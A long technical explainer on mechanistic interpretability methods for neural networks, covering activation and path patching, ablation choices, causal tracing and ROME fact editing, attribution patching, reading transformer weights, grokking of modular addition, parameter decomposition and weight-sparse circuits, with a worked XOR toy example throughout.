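The corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would show where the model selects which fact to recall. Patching a component that works the same way for both prompts has no effect, even if the model needs that component to answer.

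The choice of metric also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. They therefore prefer to measure the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores, which better reflects how a transformer adds up its components' outputs. But this measure can mislead too. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer the higher score, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that score and appear to help the right answer. They recommend checking each answer's score separately.

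### Sufficient and necessary activations

In denoising, researchers put an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. In noising, they put a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep the answer.

These tests can give different results on the same network. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if both A and B work. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either of them makes the answer wrong. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough to correct the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who uses only one kind of patch can therefore miss components that matter.

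Restoring an activation can be sufficient to bring back the answer even if most of the computation happened elsewhere in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean value already reflects the earlier computation. Restoring only the head doesn't, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Yet noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary.

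*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who call a set of components "the mechanism" after finding that patching it changes a behaviour. Other sets may be equally sufficient, and the network might have given the same answer without this one. The paper endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions as a practical step towards solving this problem.

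### Path patching

An ordinary patch can affect every later component, so it doesn't show which of them used the changed activation. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of its input unchanged. This is possible in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. To patch the path from head A to a later head C, one can subtract A's clean output from C's input and add A's corrupted output, without changing the input to any other component.

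Heimersheim and Nanda use this method to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects component C only through component B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or partly cancels the signal. Patching the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second arrangement.

In the XOR network, changing x1 from 1 to 0 on the input (1,1) raises the output by 1. If only h1 receives the change, the output falls by 1, and if only h2 receives it, the output rises by 2. Path patching therefore separates two opposing effects that are combined in the total effect of x1.

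### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers often ablate a component when they don't have a second prompt that differs in the right way, or when they want to know what the component contributes in general and not only how it distinguishes one prompt from another. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its output on another input, often one chosen at random.

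The results for h2 in the XOR network differ considerably. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 1/4. Resampling replaces h2 with the value it takes on one of the four inputs, chosen at random, so the new value is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4.

| Input | Normal output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 1/4 | h2 resampled (probability 3/4 or 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or −2 |
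| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 or 0 |
| Average squared change | | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation gives the clearest picture here because it changes only the output for (1,1). The other outputs stay the same because h2 is already 0 on those inputs. If h2 were normally 5 there, setting it to 0 would change those outputs too. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. In this network, however, mean ablation sets h2 to 1/4, a value it never normally takes, and changes all four outputs.

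Resampling uses only values that h2 does take, but it can still create hidden states that no input produces. The network's four inputs produce only three hidden states, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Zero ablation of h2 on the input (1,1) creates the state (2,0). Resampling can also create this state, as well as (0,1) and (1,1). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of replacement value in language models can change which components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour.

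### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model correctly completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the same prompt but added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and one token position, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

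Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States near the end of the prompt and the end of the network also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject came mainly from MLP layers, whose outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

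In another experiment, Meng and colleagues again restored states at the subject, but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values to block the restored states from acting through them. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the lower layers identify the subject, MLP layers in the middle add facts about it, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

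The details differ between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the analysis on GPT-J and found a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The paper attributes this to the model recognising a name that spans several tokens. A similar experiment that froze the attention outputs suggested that attention was not important for recalling the fact itself.

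### Does the location show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the weights. They treated the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector k, which identifies the subject, into a value vector v, which contains facts about it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds a key k* for the subject and a value v* that makes the model give a new answer. It then replaces W with:

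W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit interference with other facts. Multiplying the new weight matrix by k* gives exactly v*.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary training of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, so this figure alone is weak evidence of where the model had stored the facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, which checked whether new answers carried over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects. ROME managed both, while other methods fell short on one or the other.

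If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME changed the fact at the same layer. They measured ROME's success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

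At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edit success was slightly negatively correlated with the tracing effect (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally use, yet edits within that range still worked.

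This result may partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there is little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. However, they report that the result also held for other localisation and editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

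They then tried editing tasks closer to causal tracing. In Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the correct answer even though noise has been added to the subject, much as restoring an activation does in tracing. Tracing effects were somewhat related to editing success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

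These findings show that a successful edit does not confirm where the model stored the original fact, though causal tracing may still be right about which activations can restore an answer. Even in the XOR network, we can make the output 1 on the input (1,1), without changing the other outputs, by changing either the output weight on h2 from −2 to −1 or the bias of h2 from −1 to −1.5. Both edits turn XOR into OR, so we cannot infer from their success which layer was responsible for the original exception.

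### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using gradients, which are the rates at which the output score would change if each activation changed slightly. Networks compute gradients during training anyway, in a calculation called a backward pass. If a is an activation, a + δ is its value in the other run and M is the output score, then:

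actual effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate multiplies the score's rate of change with respect to each activation by the full change in that activation, then adds the results. This is exact if the score depends linearly on the activations, but can be badly wrong otherwise. In the XOR network, both hidden units are active on the input (1,1), so a small increase in either input raises h1 and h2 by the same amount and lowers the output at a rate of 1. For a change from (1,1) to (0,0), the estimate is (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 2. The actual effect is 0, because the output is 0 for both (1,1) and (0,0).

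Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the method's error in language models to the later layers' response to the patch. Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the patched component's activation function. But across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

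Their own correction adds a term for the network's curvature:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change with the activation. One extra backward pass gives the required product without calculating the whole matrix. For large changes, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into several steps and recalculate the gradient and correction at each one.

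They tested the method partly on a task known as indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The following errors are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
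|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error in some cases but leaves about half the range on the factual tasks, where researchers would still need to run real patches before trusting the estimates. The correction also assumes that the score changes smoothly. The XOR network's units have sharp corners, and the second derivatives are zero on either side of a corner, so a one-step correction would leave the mistaken estimate of 2 unchanged. Smaller steps would help because the gradient changes sign along the way.

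Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components and caught 89 per cent of those whose error exceeded half the true effect. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had an error that large, but a false alarm requires only an extra calculation. In one GPT-2 example, attribution patching underestimated an attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true effect ranked 7th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

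### Unnatural activations

Even an exact patch can give misleading results if it creates a state that never occurs normally, because the later layers may respond in a way that they never do on real inputs. Suppose we add a unit g = max(0, h1 − 2h2 − 1) to the XOR network, after the hidden layer, and add 10g to the output. In all three natural hidden states g is 0, so the network still computes XOR. But if we set h2 to 0 on the input (1,1), g becomes 1 and the output becomes 12, compared with 2 without the extra unit. By this test h2 seems six times as important as before, although h1, h2 and the output are unchanged on every real input.

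The noise in causal tracing also creates vectors that no word produces. Meng and colleagues report that their results are robust to different kinds of noise. However, Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and Nanda in which the model still gave the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in the original study. Restoring an activation cannot show much if the corrupted run already gives the right answer.

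Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting the run with another real prompt, which tends to keep activations closer to normal than ablation does. This doesn't fully remove the problem. After a patch from the Louvre to the Colosseum, some parts of the model contain information about Paris and others about Rome, a combination that may never occur in normal runs, like (2,0) in the XOR network. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score responses, also warns that patching can produce unnatural activations and that zero ablation does so by design.

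### Later layers that compensate

A component may look unimportant when researchers ablate it because other components take over its job. When GPT-2 completes a sentence with the name of the indirect object, certain attention heads raise the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they ablated one of these heads, backup heads became more active and did the same job. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

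Self-repair makes ablation underestimate what the original head contributes. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the 2023 paper that named the Hydra effect found that later components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the score of "Mary" would lower the score by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a limited problem in practice because the remaining 30 per cent is usually noticeable. But a researcher who ranks heads by their ablation effects could place the head in this example below one that adds 1 and has no backup.

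Path patching can separate the two effects. If one removes only the head's direct contribution to the output and keeps the later heads at their original values, the score falls by the full 2, which is what the head contributes when the model runs normally. The smaller fall of 0.6 is what the model loses without the head once the later heads have compensated, so the compensation is worth 1.4. An explanation that reports only the 0.6 leaves out most of the head's contribution.

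### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole component can be too coarse, because its activation may represent several properties at once. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can change the output as intended even though the network doesn't use that direction to represent the property being studied.

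In a simple example, a network receives x, either 0 or 1, and has to output the same number. Its three hidden units are a = x, b = x and c = 0, and its output is y = a + 2c. The network uses a but not b, which has no connection to the output. Unit c is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 for both inputs.

Suppose x = 1 is the clean input, x = 0 is the corrupted input, and we patch the direction that points equally towards b and c. The clean run has b = 1 and c = 0, so its activation has a component of 1/√2 along this direction. The corrupted run's component is 0. Adding the clean component to the corrupted run sets both b and c to 1/2. The output becomes 0 + 2·(1/2) = 1, the same as in the clean run, so the normalised effect is 1. The patch has this effect without changing a, the only unit the network normally uses to compute its answer.

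The patch works because the unit b differs between the inputs and, unrelatedly, c can affect the output. Patching either one alone does nothing. To check a successful direction, one can therefore split it into the part that later layers read and the part that they do not, and patch each alone. If the part that they read has no effect by itself, the original patch's success is not evidence that the network uses the direction.

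The paper also reports such illusions in real language models, for indirect objects and for factual recall. It connects them to ROME, because a rank-one change to the weights can have much the same effect as a patch along one direction. This is one explanation for why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitive and desirable, and that the cases in real models resulted from how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network supports part of this reply. A direction that points equally towards a and b includes b, which the network ignores, but patching along this direction works because of a, which the network uses. Including an ignored unit is therefore not enough to discredit a direction. Whether a pathway counts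 as dormant also depends on the inputs, because a unit that is 0 on every prompt in one experiment may be active on other prompts. But the patch through b and c is still misleading, because it restores the right output by a route that the network doesn't use on either of its two inputs.

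## Reading the weights

Experiments on activations show a network's behaviour only on the inputs that researchers chose. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them could in principle cover all of the network's behaviour, including on inputs nobody has tried. For the same reason, some researchers try to derive proofs about networks from their weights.

The XOR network's mechanism is easy to read from its weights. Both hidden units receive x1 and x2 with equal weights, so each depends only on the sum of the inputs. The bias of −1 on h2 keeps it at zero until the sum exceeds 1. The output layer adds h1 and subtracts twice h2, so the output rises with the sum up to 1 and then falls at the same rate, reaching 0 when both inputs are 1.

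This reading contains more information than the table of four inputs. For example, it implies that the network outputs 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and −1 for (3, 0).

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

A transformer's weights are harder to read, partly because individual matrix entries mean little. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made attention heads easier to analyse by multiplying the matrices that always act together.

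Each head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the residual stream x_i at the current position i into a query, and W_K turns the residual stream x_j at each position j up to i into a key. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the head's score for looking from i to j is the dot product of the two:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

A softmax function turns these scores into proportions A_ij that add up to 1. W_V then turns each x_j into a value, and W_O converts the weighted average of the values back into a vector for the residual stream:

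output(i) = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Two products therefore describe the head completely:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key product W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value product W_OV determines what it copies from them. The separate matrices are partly arbitrary. If we double every number in W_Q and halve every number in W_K, both matrices change but W_QK and the head's behaviour stay the same.

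The products can also be expressed in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their starting vectors, and let W_U be the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. For a head in the first layer, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token, ignoring position. W_U W_OV W_E is a table of how attending to each token directly changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but calculating them doesn't require running the model on any text.

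### Two heads that continue a pattern

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text mentions "Mary Jones" and later reaches "Mary" again, the head raises the score of "Jones". It can do this only with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Jones", it adds information about "Mary" to the residual stream.
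2. At the second "Mary", the induction head compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at "Jones" now contains information about "Mary", so the two match.
3. The induction head attends to "Jones" and raises the score of that token.

We can find this arrangement in the weights. If the earlier head attends only to the previous token, it adds W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_{j−1} to the residual stream at position j. The induction head's score for position j then includes this term:

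x_iᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_{j−1}

In terms of tokens, the matching table is W_Eᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ W_E and the copying table is W_U W_OV⁽²⁾ W_E. An induction head should have large positive values on the diagonal of both tables. Those in the matching table mean that the head attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token, and those in the copying table mean that it raises the score of the token at that position. The diagonal includes every token, so we can predict from the weights that the model will also complete pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

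Elhage and colleagues analysed small attention-only models. In larger models, the residual stream also contains the outputs of many other heads and MLP layers, so these tables describe only some of the routes by which a token can influence the output. The tables also show scores rather than proportions, so a high score for "Jones" has little effect if another position has a much higher one.

### How a transformer learned modular addition

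Researchers have explained the weights of one small transformer with an MLP layer in much more detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7.

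Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon learned these pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. At a frequency k, the angle for a number is 2πk/113 times that number. Let α, β and γ be the angles for a, b and a possible answer c. The algorithm has three steps:

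1. The embedding turns a into cos α and sin α, and b into cos β and sin β.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to represent the angle of the sum:

   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate the following and add up the results for all frequencies:

   cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

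The third step needs only multiplication by constants, because cos γ and sin γ are fixed for each answer and the network can store them in its weights. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer can come close at one frequency, as when an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998 at k = 14. But if the five frequencies the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) have equal weight, this wrong answer gets a total of only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

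The first evidence for this account came from the weights. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to express the embedding weights as a sum of waves over the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant degree, and the rest of the network made substantial use of five of them. They then multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get the matrix that turns neuron activations into scores for the 113 answers. They could reconstruct this matrix from ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

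Each of these ten waves corresponds to a combination of neuron activations. If the account is right, each combination should be a multiple of cos(α + β) or sin(α + β) at the matching frequency. These functions explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in the ten combinations. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

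Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers higher probabilities:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten predicted combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the answer scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
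| Replace the answer scores with a sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten predicted combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten combinations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not.

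This is unusually strong evidence, because the weights, activations and ablations all support the same algorithm and the task has few enough inputs to test every one. But the explanation is incomplete. Several simplified versions of the network outperform it, so the network must also do something that the algorithm leaves out and that slightly hurts performance. Also, 79 neurons don't closely fit a single-frequency formula. The evidence for the second step comes mainly from fitting formulas to activations. Nanda and colleagues did not derive from the weights how neurons that only set negative inputs to zero can multiply sines and cosines.

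Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. By both measures, the network gradually built the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its answers to new pairs were still poor. Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly only afterwards, when the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

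### Different accounts of the same arithmetic

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to other group operations, which combine two items into a third. For example, reordering a list twice is equivalent to a single reordering. The paper proposed that networks represent each item as a matrix and multiply the matrices. On this account, modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

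Networks trained on modular addition can learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that one-layer MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings can also produce a qualitatively different mechanism. The paper argues that one more abstract algorithm covers all these cases. Networks can share an algorithm at this level of description and still differ at a more detailed level. A more abstract account therefore covers more networks but gives less information about the weights of any one of them.

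How simple the weights look also depends on how researchers describe them mathematically. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of the wrong kind of Fourier transform. For a prime p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number g modulo p, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. With the transform suited to multiplication, the embedding needed few frequencies and the neurons formed clear groups. Without this transform, a researcher could easily have concluded that the weights had no simple structure.

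### Why larger networks are harder to read

Language models pose several problems that the modular addition network largely avoids. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other.

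For example, a network can store three features in two numbers by using directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

All three features affect the first number, so it is polysemantic. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the three results are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and applying max(0, z) to each gives the correct result, (1, 0, 0). But if the first two features are active together, the result is (1/2, 1/2, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

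This makes the weights misleading. In the example, they connect each feature to the other two with a strength of −1/2, as if the features suppressed each other. If no two features ever occur together, these connections do not affect the result. Large networks may contain many such connections, which exist only because the features share space. The weights apply to every input, including combinations of features that never occur, and the weights alone do not show which combinations do.

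Nonlinear functions also make weights hard to interpret. The two matrices of an MLP layer cannot be multiplied together as W_O and W_V can, because they are separated by a nonlinear function whose effect depends on the input. In the XOR network, h2 has no effect on the output when the sum of the inputs is below 1, but reduces the output when the sum is above 1. We can work through each case for two hidden units, but there are far too many cases in a network with thousands of units in each of many layers.

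### Splitting the weights into simple components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that are meant to be better units of analysis than neurons or heads. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method and tested it on toy models. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. However, each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many would be active on each input.

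Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach more practical. They split each weight matrix into simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes to the next activations along another, U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. A small trained network estimates the importance g_c(x) of each subcomponent for an input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor:

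m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1

If a subcomponent has an importance of 1, the factor is always 1, and if its importance is 0, the factor can be anything from 0 to 1. Training aims to make the subcomponents add up to the original weights, keep the network's output the same despite the random factors, and keep the importance values as low as possible.

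The XOR network shows why the factors need to be random. We can split its output weights (1, −2) into (1, 0) and (0, −2), which contribute 2 and −2 on the input (1,1). If we remove both components, the output is still 0, so from a test that removes all supposedly unimportant components together, we could conclude that the network needs neither. If we multiply them by random factors m_1 and m_2 instead, the output is 2m_1 − 2m_2, which is wrong unless the factors happen to be equal. This shows that both components matter on this input. On (0,1) and (1,0), only the first matters, and on (0,0) neither does.

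This 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) then applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version tries random factors and also searches for the factors that damage the output most.

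The decomposition split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token position. Providing between half and four times as many subcomponents barely changed the number in use. This suggests that the decomposition depends on the model's weights and not just on how many subcomponents researchers allow.

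Many subcomponents have recognisable roles, such as responding to punctuation or to forms of "to be". Some work across several attention heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make multiple heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query subcomponents in the same layer changed average attention very little. A researcher who examined each head separately could easily miss this mechanism.

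The decomposition is less successful at reproducing the model's predictions. With all the subcomponents in place, its loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the important ones, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8 per cent of its training. The decomposition did even worse in the method's own stress test, which searches for the most damaging factors. Its predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 search steps, and by 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because a search can also exploit random noise in unused parts of the model, but they would like theirs to be much more robust. They also say they have not yet explained how the subcomponents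 interact at the model's nonlinear functions.

By September 2026, researchers had applied a different method to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, but only one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have billions. The method trains components to reproduce the output of each matrix directly, and links every component to a feature in the model's activations.

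Cao and colleagues compared the methods by giving a language model four examples that activate a component and one that does not, and asking it to find the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix, their components scored 57 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20 per cent for guessing. Removing their components from the weights also had more targeted effects on chosen features. But they dropped the requirements that components must add up to the original weights and that removing unimportant components must preserve the output, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. The odd-one-out test measures how coherent a component looks to a judge, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

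All these methods also lose some of the original advantage of studying weights. They identify which components matter by running the network on data, so they can miss a mechanism that the data never activates.

### Networks trained to have readable weights

One can also train a new network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations to about one non-zero value in four. The sparse weights leave each neuron with only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

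To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses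 9 of them.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method should fail on long nested lists, because more tokens would lower the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make a simple list look nested. The full sparse model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to the long lists.

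These correct predictions are good evidence for the explanation, because they were about how the full model handles new kinds of input. But this circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out 59 other nodes with another 1,217 connections. The circuit also represents nesting depth by the size of an activation, so describing only when the activation is on or off would miss part of the mechanism.

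To validate their circuits, Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside a circuit with its average activation, which preserved performance on the task, and ablated the few nodes inside it, which severely damaged performance. They concede that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness". A node's average activation can preserve the right answer even if the node normally does something the explanation omits. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with others that are equivalent according to the explanation.

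Sparse models, whose weights are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

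They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with learned functions that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results suggest the two models share some representations, but don't show that the dense model uses the same circuits.

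## Circuits: explaining one behaviour with part of the network

Gao and colleagues found small circuits in models they had trained to have few connections. In an ordinary language model, every attention head and MLP layer can affect all the later ones, so researchers have to search for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour.

Researchers usually represent the model as a graph. Each attention head and MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs through the residual stream from each node to every later one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output. Ideally, it is the smallest part that behaves like the whole model on a given task.

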